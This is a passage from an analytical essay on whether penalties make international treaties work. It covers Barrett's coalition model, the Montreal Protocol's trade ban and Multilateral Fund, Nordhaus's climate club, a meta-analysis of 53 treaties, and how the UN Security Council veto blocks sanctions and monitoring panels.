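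Managerial writers credit transparency for this, since an inspector can see a tank in port, while oil dumped overboard at night goes unseen. Downs and colleagues reply that inspections would have achieved little without the threat of detention. The two changes came together, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed. The penalty was also practical because it fell on a shipowner. A port official could impose it in an afternoon, and no government had to confront another.

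One weakness of the enforcement view is that whenever states keep a demanding treaty without penalties, the view's defenders can say the treaty demanded less than it seemed to. Downs and colleagues come close to this with the arms treaties from the end of the Cold War, which required deep cuts and had no penalties. They suggest that those treaties may have demanded less than they appear to, because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons no longer existed. But in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved, it agreed with the United States to eliminate both countries' intermediate-range missiles.

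Downs and colleagues also concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for compliance than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They still emphasize penalties because, they argue, policymakers know much more about using penalties than about deliberately changing prices or ideas.

### Why few states join

The states in these examples have already signed. Scott Barrett, who later helped run the pledge-and-review experiment, studied the earlier decision whether to join in a 1994 article on self-enforcing environmental agreements. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. It needs no court to enforce it because every state is already doing what suits it best.

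Suppose 100 countries share a polluted sea. Each country that cleans up pays $10 million and produces $3 million in benefits for each of the 100, including itself. A country acting alone would lose $7 million. Three countries acting together would each gain $9 million and pay $10 million, so they wouldn't do it. Four would each gain $12 million and come out $2 million ahead. None of the four would leave, because the other three would then stop cleaning up and the benefits would disappear.

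A fifth country has no reason to join the four. It receives $12 million without paying anything, whereas if it joined, it would receive $15 million but pay $10 million, leaving it with $5 million. The agreement therefore stays at four members, although every country would be at least $278 million better off if all 100 took part.

The members could threaten to stop cleaning up whenever a country leaves, but nobody would believe them. If all 100 had joined and one left, each of the other 99 would still gain $297 million from an effort that costs it $10 million, so they would carry on.

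High participation is possible in this example, but only when there is little to gain from it. If each country's cleanup were worth just $110,000 to every country, itself included, an agreement would need 91 members to pay for itself. It could attract all 91, but each would gain only $10,000. Barrett's own model is more realistic, with costs that rise gradually, but it similarly finds that self-enforcing agreements have many members mainly where cooperation adds little to what states would do anyway.

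A trade ban can change this. In the first version of the example, suppose that members refuse to trade with outsiders and that trade between any two countries is worth $500,000 a year to each. A country that joins pays a net $7 million for its own cleanup and loses its trade with everyone outside, while a country that stays out loses its trade with every member. Joining becomes cheaper than staying out once 57 others have joined, and each new member strengthens the incentive for the rest. The same ban can therefore leave a treaty with almost no members or bring in every country, depending on how many join at the start. The threat is also easier to believe than a threat to resume polluting, because once nearly everyone has joined, each member gives up only its trade with the few countries left outside.

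### How the Montreal Protocol changed the incentives

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. This made it likely that enough countries would join for exclusion from their trade to matter. The parties then had to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties, and later exports to them. They extended the import ban to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country outside the treaty could escape the bans by showing that it was meeting the limits anyway.

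Under the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, a country that stayed out risked losing its supply of CFCs if it did not make its own, and losing customers if it exported refrigerators. South Korea, which joined in 1992, is the usual example of such an exporter. The ban also gave chemical companies less reason to move production to countries outside the treaty, because they would lose access to the largest markets.

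The ban alone did not persuade China and India, which together had more than a third of the world's people and could have made their own CFCs. Their governments objected that rich countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million and promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty also gave developing countries ten more years to meet its limits. Every country has since joined, and the parties have phased out about 98 percent of the chemicals the treaty controls.

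Downs and colleagues nevertheless count the Montreal Protocol as a shallow treaty. They quote Barrett's 1994 view that it may not have improved much on what countries would have done without it, and they note that most of the emissions cuts came before ratification. The United States, for example, expected the benefits to Americans to far exceed the costs even if it acted alone, mainly because fewer people would get skin cancer.

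This describes the 1987 text reasonably well, which required rich countries only to halve their consumption of CFCs by the end of the century. It fits the later treaty less well. In 1990 and 1992 the parties agreed to a complete phase-out, with a deadline of January 1996 for rich countries, and brought in developing countries that had much weaker reasons to act alone. In his book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett himself gave the trade ban considerable credit.

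The parties used money and pressure together when members fell short. A committee of ten parties examines such cases and can recommend assistance, a caution or the suspension of treaty rights, including trading rights. In May 1995, Russia and several of its neighbors announced they would miss the 1996 deadline, in large part because their economies had collapsed. The parties supported international funding for Russia on the condition that it report regularly, and they restricted its CFC exports. The others adopted this decision over Russia's objection. Donor governments later paid Russian factories to close their production lines, which shut at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

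A more recent violation ended without a formal penalty. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one type of CFC had been rising since about 2012, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell sharply within about two years. Publicity seems to have been a major reason for the crackdown, though China also had valuable trading rights to protect.

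Much of this history supports the managerial view. Money helped bring in China and India, and Russia received help as well as restrictions. Substitutes for CFCs also turned out to be cheaper than many companies had feared, which reduced the temptation to cheat. But without the trade ban, rich countries might have had to pay many more governments to join, and those governments could have held out for more money. The Russian case suggests that help can also serve as a penalty, because a state that depends on it can be threatened with losing it. No comparable treaty used only the ban or only the fund, so their separate effects are unknown.

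In 2016, the parties kept both when they extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The ban on trading hydrofluorocarbons with non-parties does not start until 2033.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Carbon dioxide is harder to tackle with a trade ban, because almost every product takes energy to make. In a 2015 article on "climate clubs", the economist William Nordhaus proposed a general tariff instead. Each member would set a domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum, such as $25 per ton of carbon dioxide. It could use a tax or tradable permits, and would keep the revenue. The members would charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside the club.

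Nordhaus was trying to solve the problem in Barrett's model. Suppose a ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage around the world and one country bears a tenth of it. If that country considers only its own interests, it will want a carbon price of about $2.50. Charging $25 would require it to spend a good deal, mostly for the benefit of other countries, and it would benefit from their emissions cuts even if it did nothing. The tariff penalizes it for staying out.

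Nordhaus considered tariffs based on the carbon emitted in making each import. He thought they would be complicated, and too weak because much of a country's carbon dioxide comes from producing things it doesn't export, such as electricity for its own households. A uniform tariff is crude, but customs officials already know how to collect one.

He tested the idea in an economic model that divided the world into fifteen regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 and tariffs from zero to 10 percent. Without a tariff, the only stable clubs cut emissions very little. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region. At $50 the club needed a higher tariff, and at $100 even a 10 percent tariff did not produce high participation.

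The limit arises for the same reason as in the two-state example. If each further ton costs steadily more to cut, doubling the carbon price roughly quadruples the cost of membership, but a 5 percent tariff hurts an outsider no more than before. A modest tariff can therefore support only a climate policy of limited ambition.

Unlike most sanctions, the tariff can benefit the countries that impose it. A large group of importers can push part of a small tariff's cost onto foreign sellers, who lower their prices to keep the business. Members therefore have less reason to let the penalty lapse, provided outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus made the large assumption that governments would change trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation. Members would also need the confidence to put tariffs on a major economy that refused to join.

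No group of governments has tried Nordhaus's version. The G7, a group of large rich democracies, announced a "Climate Club" in 2022, but the club has no tariff on outsiders. The European Union's carbon border charge, which took full legal effect in January 2026, is closer to the design he rejected. It applies to the emissions from making steel, cement and a few other goods, and importers owe less if the producer has paid a carbon price at home. That gives the EU's trading partners a reason to price carbon, but only for a small part of what they sell.

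### The record across 53 treaties

The Montreal Protocol is one treaty, and climate clubs with tariffs exist only in models. Broader evidence comes from a 2022 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, in which a team led from York University in Toronto combined the existing statistical research on treaties. Two members of the team, Poirier and Hoffman, summarize the results for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. They conclude that only trade and finance treaties have consistently achieved what they were meant to.

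Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016), in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had set out the method in advance. They searched ten databases of published research and one of dissertations. Studies qualified if they estimated numerically how an international law had affected countries, on outcomes ranging from health and trade to human rights and armed conflict. Two reviewers were to screen each title and abstract independently, and pairs of reviewers were to read the full text of the remaining studies.

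Mathieu Poirier said in a Nautilus interview, *Do International Treaties Work?*, that his team had searched about 24,000 records. The team found 224 relevant studies, 82 of which gave enough detail for their results to be combined. It analyzed 53 treaties in all. The figure of 250,000 treaties that news reports often mention is the number in existence.

The team couldn't average the results directly because a rise in trade and a change in a torture score have no common unit. Instead, it divided each estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, to get a Z-statistic. An effect about twice as large as its standard error is usually called statistically significant. The team then pooled the Z-statistics by field and tested whether treaties with particular features did better.

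A Z-statistic depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Four times as many independent observations would halve the standard error and double the Z-statistic, even if the treaty's effect were the same. Economists who study trade often have records for thousands of pairs of countries over decades, so the method may favor trade treaties. The 2016 plan proposed a measure based on the difference in average outcomes, which does not grow with the sample size.

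The table combines the team's results with the counts of enforcement mechanisms reported by Yun, in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds*.

| Field | Pooled result | Treaties with an enforcement mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | Consistent intended effects | 9 of 20 |
| Environment | No significant intended effect | 2 of 5 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | No significant intended effect in any of the four | 0 of 28 |

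Some treaties were associated with harm. Countries that ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had worse human rights records afterward and more child labor. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. By contrast, one of the largest beneficial effects in the study was a fall in child labor associated with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor of the World Trade Organization (WTO).

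The team also compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. It counted a treaty as having enforcement if a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion from a treaty body. Only enforcement was associated with better results. This counts against the managerial view, which relies heavily on oversight and transparency. But the study did not test the main managerial remedy, which is money and technical assistance.

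### Does enforcement cause the better results?

The enforcement finding is based on very few treaties. By Yun's count, only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had an enforcement mechanism, and both were environmental. Many studies may have examined those two treaties, but they can't show how well a third would work. If the two happened to have cheap technical solutions or rich sponsors, those advantages could easily have produced the results attributed to enforcement.

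Trade and finance treaties should have provided a better test, since nine had enforcement and eleven did not. Poirier told Nautilus that the two groups worked equally well. Supporters of enforcement can plausibly reply that trade treaties rarely need a penalty clause, because reciprocity already deters cheating. If so, the presence of a clause is a poor measure of whether a country would lose by cheating.

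States also choose which penalties to accept. A government that already means to comply loses little by agreeing to sanctions, so treaties with enforcement may do well because they attract states that would have complied anyway. But if drafters add penalties mainly where the temptation to cheat is strongest, penalties will look less effective than they are. The 2022 study can't show which bias is larger.

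Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, show how badly this kind of selection can mislead. They repeated 94 statistical analyses from sixteen published studies on subjects with little connection to trade, such as torture, literacy and whether a country has a legislature, and added GATT or WTO membership to each as a possible cause. Membership should have appeared significant by chance in nine or ten of the analyses, but it did in about a third. The usual statistical corrections did not solve the problem, and some made it worse.

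The researchers then tested the effect of CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species. Joining it appeared to reduce infant mortality by 8.1 percent, but rules on trading rare animals and plants are unlikely to have caused that. Countries that join treaties evidently differ from those that don't in ways that researchers fail to measure. The GATT's apparent effect on child labor is suspect for the same reason, as are some of the harmful effects attributed to human rights treaties.

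However, the political scientists Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins argued in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both attract states already inclined to comply and change what they do afterward, so evidence of the first effect does not rule out the second. They were defending Simmons's earlier research on an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments abroad.

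The timing of the effects in the 2022 study suggests selection but doesn't prove it. Studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may influence governments. But governments that had already decided to change their policies would probably sign at about the time they changed them, which would produce the same pattern. Either way, a penalty available only after a treaty enters into force is unlikely to explain improvements that came earlier.

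A better test would compare binding and non-binding promises on the same subject. Francois, Hoekman and colleagues (2023) did this in *Pursuing Environmental and Social Objectives through Trade Agreements* for clauses on labor standards, civil rights and the environment. Using data on more than 120 countries over several decades, they distinguished enforceable clauses from non-binding ones and compared countries that adopted them with similar countries that had not. They found no evidence that the labor or civil rights clauses improved conditions, and the results for the environment were mixed.

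That result suggests that writing a penalty into a treaty is not enough, but it is weaker evidence about penalties that governments actually use. The United States brought a labor case against Guatemala under a Central American trade agreement, and in 2017 a panel rejected it, partly because the United States had not shown that most of the labor violations affected trade. Because the complaint took about nine years and failed, an employer in Guatemala would have had little reason to fear it.

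Newer research supports the contrast between trade and other fields more clearly than it supports the finding on enforcement. Pooled estimates now suggest that WTO membership raises trade between two members by about 23 percent on average, although estimates vary widely with the methods used. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* describes a 2025 *Nature* article in which Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater argue that most environmental treaties have not been effective. They blame a system that produces many meetings and decisions but little practical change. Their example is the proposed treaty on plastic pollution, whose negotiators failed to agree even on the basics in August 2025.

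## The case that sanctions stop at the great powers: the Security Council veto

In 1995 the parties to the Montreal Protocol restricted Russia's CFC exports over Russia's objection. In the United Nations Security Council, Russia could have blocked the restrictions by itself. The Council is the only body that can legally require every country to impose sanctions. Each of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them, and the Council has never sanctioned any of the five.

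Some critics think the veto settles the argument about penalties. They accept that a sanction can deter a small state, but treaties on weapons or the climate depend mostly on what the largest states do, and nobody can order sanctions on those states. The same would hold for AI, since the United States and China are both permanent members. The critics are right about the law, but the record shows a wider problem. Permanent members have vetoed sanctions mostly to protect other governments, and lately they have also used the veto to stop experts from reporting on sanctions that remain in force.

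### How the Council imposes sanctions

The Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent, and the General Assembly, which includes all 193 UN member states, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Before imposing sanctions, the Council must find at least a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter. Article 41 then lets it choose measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade, transport and communications, wholly or partly, and breaking off diplomatic relations.

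Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, in *Chapter V*, requires nine votes for any Security Council decision that is not procedural, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Under Article 25, every UN member must then carry out the decision, including those that opposed it. The Council has long treated only a vote against as a veto, although Article 27(3), read literally, would also let a permanent member block a resolution by abstaining. So the 1992 sanctions on Libya passed with ten votes even though China abstained. Abstaining is useful to a government that dislikes a sanction but does not want to be seen protecting the target.

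A sanctions resolution usually creates a committee of all fifteen Council members, which keeps the list of people and companies whose assets governments must freeze. The committee works by consensus, so any member can block a name. The Council often also appoints a panel of independent experts, who trace ships, shell companies and bank transfers and report on who is evading the sanctions. Governments enforce them through their own laws.

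The sanctions can outlast the panel. The sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year, and a permanent member could veto the renewal.

A permanent member may even vote on sanctions against itself. Article 27(3) of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only on decisions under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement, and under a related provision on regional organizations. Sanctions come under Chapter VII. If a permanent member seized a neighbor's island, it would have to abstain on a resolution urging the two to negotiate, but it could veto an arms embargo on itself.

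Even the narrow duty to abstain has fallen out of use. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the research organization Security Council Report, notes eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951 and cites a scholar who found sixteen failures to comply between 1952 and 1990.

The veto also lets a permanent member block enforcement of an International Court of Justice ruling against it. In June 1986, the court ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbors. The Charter lets a state that wins a case ask the Council to enforce the judgment, and Nicaragua did. In October, eleven members voted for a resolution that only called for full compliance, three abstained, and the United States vetoed it.

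### The League of Nations and the bargain of 1945

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, gave no such protection to a great power that went to war. Its founding treaty treated a member's attack on another in breach of its promises as an act of war against all the other members, who were to cut off trade with the attacker. Italy held a permanent seat on the League's Council when it invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, but it could not block the League's response. Within about a week, some fifty governments agreed that Italy had broken the treaty.

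In November 1935 League members stopped lending to Italy, selling it arms and buying its goods. They also banned sales to Italy of rubber, tin and several other materials, but not oil, coal or steel. Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. The British and French governments feared that harsher measures would start a war with Italy or push it toward Germany. The United States, then the largest oil producer, was not a League member. Italian troops took Addis Ababa in May 1936, the League dropped the sanctions in July, and Italy left the organization the following year.

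One reading of this case is that a great power will fight or leave before it gives in. Another is that the sanctions were too weak to be a good test, since Italy's army ran on imported oil and could go on importing it. According to Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini later said that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. He may have been exaggerating, but the remark is a reason not to treat 1935 as proof that such sanctions can't work. The case does show that members with the power to hurt Italy would not do so when they expected to bear the consequences, even though the League's rules required it.

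According to Security Council Report, the governments that drafted the UN Charter in 1945 gave several reasons for the veto. The League of Nations' usual voting rule had let any member of its Council block action, and limiting the veto to five states was meant to make deadlock less common. The veto was also meant to keep the strongest states committed to the new organization, since the League had suffered because the United States never joined. And enforcement might involve the great powers' own armed forces, so they wanted to be able to refuse.

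China, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States said in a joint statement that they could not be expected to take on such duties "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred". Smaller states objected that this violated the equality of states. Tom Connally, an American senator at the San Francisco conference, told their delegates that if they defeated the veto, they would have to report at home that they had also torn up the Charter, and he then tore up his copy.

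The best modern defense of the veto develops the same point. If a simple majority of the Council could have ordered a worldwide embargo on Russia in February 2022, it could also have authorized force, because Article 42 uses the same voting rule. Russia would very probably have ignored the embargo, and might have left the UN. Every other government would have had to choose between breaking its duty under the Charter and joining an economic war against a state with thousands of nuclear weapons. On this view, the veto protects the Council's members by blocking the Council before it can commit them to a conflict that might destroy them.

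The worry about losing members has some historical support. Japan left the League in 1933 over a report that criticized its conquest of Manchuria, even though no one had imposed sanctions on it. But a state can also lose influence by staying away. The Soviet Union boycotted the Council from January 1950, and in its absence the other members authorized military help for South Korea. The Soviet Union responded by returning in August to use its veto.

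The defense of the veto is strong when the proposed target is a permanent member, but much weaker when a permanent member is protecting someone else. Freezing the assets of a few Syrian generals would not have started a war with Russia or made Russia leave the UN.

### How a treaty violation reaches the Council

Most treaties have no route to the Security Council beyond the right of any state to complain to it. Some weapons treaties have inspectorates that can refer a case. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors report to a board of 35 governments, none of which has a veto, and the board can report a violator to the Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the agency cannot itself punish a violator beyond steps such as withdrawing its own assistance. It supplies information, and the Council decides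 on sanctions.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) works similarly. It can inspect a suspected site on twelve hours' notice, and the inspected state may not refuse. The treaty's members can suspend a violator's rights, and they are supposed to bring especially grave cases to the Council.

The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, but this procedure was close to useless against the Soviet Union, the treaty's largest known violator, because it had a veto there. Wasil and colleagues note that the treaty failed to detect the secret Soviet program, which defectors revealed. No state used the complaint procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Russia's draft resolution, which called for an investigation, got two votes.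 The United States, Britain and France voted against it, but it had too little support to pass even without their opposition.

Iran and North Korea are the main cases in which the nuclear route led to sanctions. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed two secret nuclear sites. In January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty after expelling the IAEA's inspectors.

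| Step | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure or withdrawal | 14 August 2002 | 10 January 2003 |
| IAEA board reports the case to the Council | 4 February 2006 | 12 February 2003 |
| First Council sanctions | 23 December 2006 | 14 October 2006 |
| Days from exposure or withdrawal to report | 1,270 | 33 |
| Days from report to sanctions | 322 | 1,340 |
| Total delay | 1,592 days (about 4 years 4 months) | 1,373 days (about 3 years 9 months) |

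The total delays are similar but have different causes. About 80 percent of the delay over Iran came before the case reached the Council. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which agreed in October 2003 to suspend uranium enrichment, and they held off on referring it to the Council while the talks seemed useful. The IAEA's board didn't formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, after Iran had restarted part of the program, and then waited more than four months to report the case. The veto can't explain this part of the delay. Not all of the time was wasted, because the suspension, though incomplete, slowed Iran's work.

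The IAEA's board acted on North Korea within five weeks, but the Council then took no action for more than three years. It met in April 2003 but issued no statement because China, which preferred to host negotiations, opposed one. North Korea declared in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons, and it tested one on 9 October 2006. Five days later, the Council unanimously imposed sanctions. It could evidently act quickly once China agreed, but by then it was too late to keep North Korea from building a bomb.

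Nobody cast a veto in either case, so neither delay appears in the veto statistics. The threat of a veto also affected what the sanctions contained. Russia was building a power reactor for Iran at Bushehr, and the 2006 resolution on Iran exempted equipment for that reactor. The permanent members eventually agreed in both cases, and the Council later passed several harsher rounds of sanctions. The Council can therefore sanction states of some importance, as long as no permanent member is determined to shield them.

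### Sanctions the permanent members have blocked

Security Council Report counts 320 vetoes by permanent members from 1946 to the end of 2025, on 264 draft resolutions and amendments. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 155, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 21 and France 18. The other two were cast in private meetings and are not officially attributed to any member. Most of the vetoes had nothing to do with sanctions. The Soviet Union, for example, used 37 of its Cold War vetoes to keep applicants out of the UN.

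Vetoes have become more common. Permanent members blocked 30 drafts from 1990 to 2014, or 1.2 a year, and 37 from 2015 to 2024, or 3.7 a year. In 2024 they blocked seven, the most since 1986. Russia cast four vetoes that year, the United States three and China one. In 2025 the United States cast two vetoes over the war in Gaza, and Russia cast two on amendments to a resolution about Ukraine.

These counts are a poor measure of the veto's effect. Sponsors often drop or weaken a draft when a permanent member threatens to block it, which diplomats call the pocket veto. Nobody has counted how often this happens. The counts can also overstate the veto's effect, because a sponsor may force a vote it expects to lose in order to embarrass the state that will cast the veto, a tactic Russia has complained about.

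Western governments used the veto to shield a partner from sanctions long before Russia and China did so regularly. France, Britain and the United States jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia between 1974 and 1981. All three had close economic ties with South Africa, and they argued that punishing it would be counterproductive. Their opposition was part of the reason the arms embargo on South Africa took so long and broader mandatory sanctions never came. The Council imposed only two sets of mandatory sanctions during the Cold War, on South Africa and the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia.

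Five vetoes since 2017 show what a permanent member can do to sanctions today.

| Date | Proposal | For, against, abstaining | Vetoed by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2017 | Sanction Syria over chemical weapons | 9, 3, 3 | China, Russia | No UN sanctions |
| 26 May 2022 | Tighten sanctions on North Korea | 13, 2, 0 | China, Russia | Sanctions unchanged |
| 30 August 2023 | Renew sanctions on Mali and their expert panel | 13, 1, 1 | Russia | Sanctions and monitoring ended |
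| 28 March 2024 | Renew the North Korea expert panel | 13, 1, 1 | Russia | Sanctions remained, monitoring ended |
| 17 September 2026 | Renew the Iran expert panel | 11, 2, 2 | China, Russia | Sanctions remained, monitoring ended |

Syria is the clearest case of a proven treaty violation that went unpunished. It joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The Council, including Russia, resolved unanimously to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria did not comply. In 2016 investigators appointed by the UN and the OPCW found that Syrian government forces had since dropped chlorine on three towns. Britain, France and the United States then proposed to freeze the assets of 21 Syrian officials, companies and agencies and to ban helicopter sales to the government.

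Russia called the draft biased and the evidence unconvincing, and President Vladimir Putin said that sanctions would damage the peace talks then under way. China said it was too early to act because the investigation was still going on. This objection would have been more credible if Russia had let the investigators continue, but that autumn it vetoed three drafts that would have extended their mandate, and the investigation ended in November 2017.

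The treaty's members then did some of what the Council could not. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify who had used chemical weapons. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organization, a small penalty for gassing civilians. Russia opposed both decisions but could not block them.

The 2022 veto on North Korea also went against an earlier commitment by the Council. In 2017 the Council had unanimously decided that, if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile, it would further restrict the country's oil imports. North Korea launched several in early 2022. The American draft would have cut permitted imports of crude oil from 4 million barrels a year to 3 million. China answered that more sanctions would raise tensions and hurt ordinary people during a COVID-19 outbreak, and Russia called sanctions a dead end. In both the Syrian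 and the North Korean case, the Council's advance commitment to a penalty had no effect because imposing it took a new resolution, which a permanent member could veto.

In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea. UN News' *General Assembly debates Russia’s veto of DPR Korea sanctions panel* reports that Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, argued that the panel had become a servant of the West and that the sanctions were failing while causing hardship. The American delegate said Russia wanted to silence the panel because it was investigating Russia's own purchases of North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine. The timing favors the American account, since Russia had voted to renew the panel every year until it had such purchases to hide.

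Nebenzia did make one good argument, that sanctions on other states come up for regular review while those on North Korea run indefinitely. Lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The legal scholar David Caron called this power the "reverse veto" in a 1993 article. It kept the main sanctions on Iraq in place until 2003, years after several Council members had turned against them. A permanent member can thus use its veto to preserve whatever happens by default. Russia could end the Mali sanctions this way because they expired each year unless the Council renewed them. The North Korea sanctions have no expiry date, so Russia used its veto to end the reporting on them instead.

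The Iran veto followed the same pattern. UN sanctions on Iran had returned in September 2025 through a procedure that needed no new vote, and Russia and China maintain that the return was illegal. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that Russia argued the underlying resolution had expired in October 2025, leaving the Council with no agenda item to discuss. China's delegate later told the General Assembly that the United States had caused the impasse by abandoning the 2015 nuclear deal and attacking Iran during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

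The British ambassador replied that the sanctions still bind every UN member, according to Newsroom America's *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). She also said that, because of the vetoes, the panel "will no longer operate". The panel had never operated, because the Council had not approved the members the Secretary-General proposed a year earlier, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). Withholding consent to the appointments had already achieved most of what the veto did. The American delegate said that experts for Yemen and the Central African Republic had met similar delays and refusals.

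Other states can replace some of the lost monitoring. After the UN panel on North Korea closed, the United States and ten of its allies or partners, including South Korea and Japan, set up their own team, which published its first report in May 2025. France has said it will study how to enforce the Iran sanctions, and a similar team is one possibility. Such a team can collect much of the same evidence, but its reports carry less weight with governments that distrust its members. Unlike the new North Korea team, the UN panel had included Chinese and Russian experts, who could at least be asked to sign its findings.

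Some recent vetoes did not concern penalties. In April 2026 China and Russia vetoed a resolution on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz that got eleven votes (UN News, *Security Council*, 2026). It demanded that Iran stop attacking ships and encouraged states to escort them, but contained no sanctions. In October Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara, and a Russian alternative then failed for lack of votes. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the UN's 35-year-old mission there would close as a result.

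Removing the veto would not by itself make sanctions work, because much of the influence that people attribute to it comes from trade and military power, which a state would keep under any voting rule. China accounts for well over 90 percent of North Korea's recorded trade. If the Council had outvoted China in 2022, Chinese customs officers would still have decided how much oil crossed the border. The veto still matters because it blocks Council orders, which give banks, insurers and shipping companies in hesitant countries a legal reason to stop dealing with the target.

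States can also impose sanctions without the Council. The United States, the European Union, Japan and others did so against Russia in 2022 and froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. No law required China or India to join them, and both bought more Russian oil.

### Attempts to limit the veto

The mildest remedy is publicity. Since April 2022, a standing rule has required the General Assembly to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the same subject. The state that cast the veto may speak first. It doesn't have to explain itself, but every vetoing state so far has chosen to speak. The Assembly held its 21st such meeting in April 2026, after the Hormuz veto (United Nations, 2026).

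There is little sign that these debates deter vetoes. The rule was two years old when the number of blocked drafts reached its highest level since 1986, though it might have been higher without the rule. In July 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution on aid deliveries to Syria, and the Council agreed on a shorter extension a few days later. This looks like a success for the rule, but the Assembly did not debate the veto until 21 July, after the compromise, and Denmark credited the Council's ten elected members. Britain, France and the United States all co-sponsored the rule, which suggests that they did not expect it to constrain them much.

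In 2015 France and Mexico launched a declaration urging permanent members not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states now support it. Another 2015 pledge, a code of conduct on genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, has the support of 130. France is the only permanent member that supports the declaration, and only France and Britain support the code. Neither country has cast a veto since December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking criticism of its invasion of Panama. China, Russia and the United States, which still use the veto, have signed neither pledge. The pledges would also cover few treaty violations, because they would apply to chemical attacks on civilians but not to something like a secret enrichment plant.

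Reviving the duty to abstain would do less than its supporters hope. Nine speakers called for its revival at the Council's November 2025 debate on its working methods, including one on behalf of a group of 27 states, but no Council member did. If Russia had obeyed the rule in February 2022, the Council might have passed a resolution condemning the invasion of Ukraine, if the text fell under Chapter VI, but Russia could still have vetoed sanctions.

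The General Assembly can do more than debate. Under a 1950 resolution called "Uniting for Peace", it can take up a crisis when a veto has blocked the Council, and it can recommend collective measures by a two-thirds majority. Nine Council members can send it the case, and because that vote is procedural, no one can veto it. The Council has done this eight times, most recently over Ukraine. In 1951 the Assembly even recommended an embargo on arms, oil and other strategic goods to communist China, whose troops were fighting UN forces in Korea. (Taiwan's government then held China's seat on the Council.)

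The procedure is weak because an Assembly recommendation binds nobody. States that already want to impose sanctions gain political support from the recommendation, but the rest can ignore it. Unlike a binding Council decision, it also does not override a state's duties under other treaties, including trade agreements.

The Assembly has done better at collecting evidence. In December 2016, with the Council deadlocked over Syria, the Assembly created a body to gather evidence of war crimes there for future trials. In November 2022 it recommended a register of the damage Russia had caused in Ukraine, and the Council of Europe set one up six months later. The Assembly could probably replace a vetoed panel of experts in the same way. A new panel would restore monitoring under the UN's name, but states would have no duty to cooperate with it, and it would not help where the Council had never imposed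 sanctions.

Abolishing or narrowing the veto would require an amendment to the Charter. Under Article 108, two-thirds of UN members (129 of 193) must vote for an amendment and ratify it, and the ratifying states must include all five permanent members. Any one of the five can therefore block a change to the veto by not ratifying it. Security Council Report thinks reform is unlikely any time soon, and the chances are probably even lower than that suggests.

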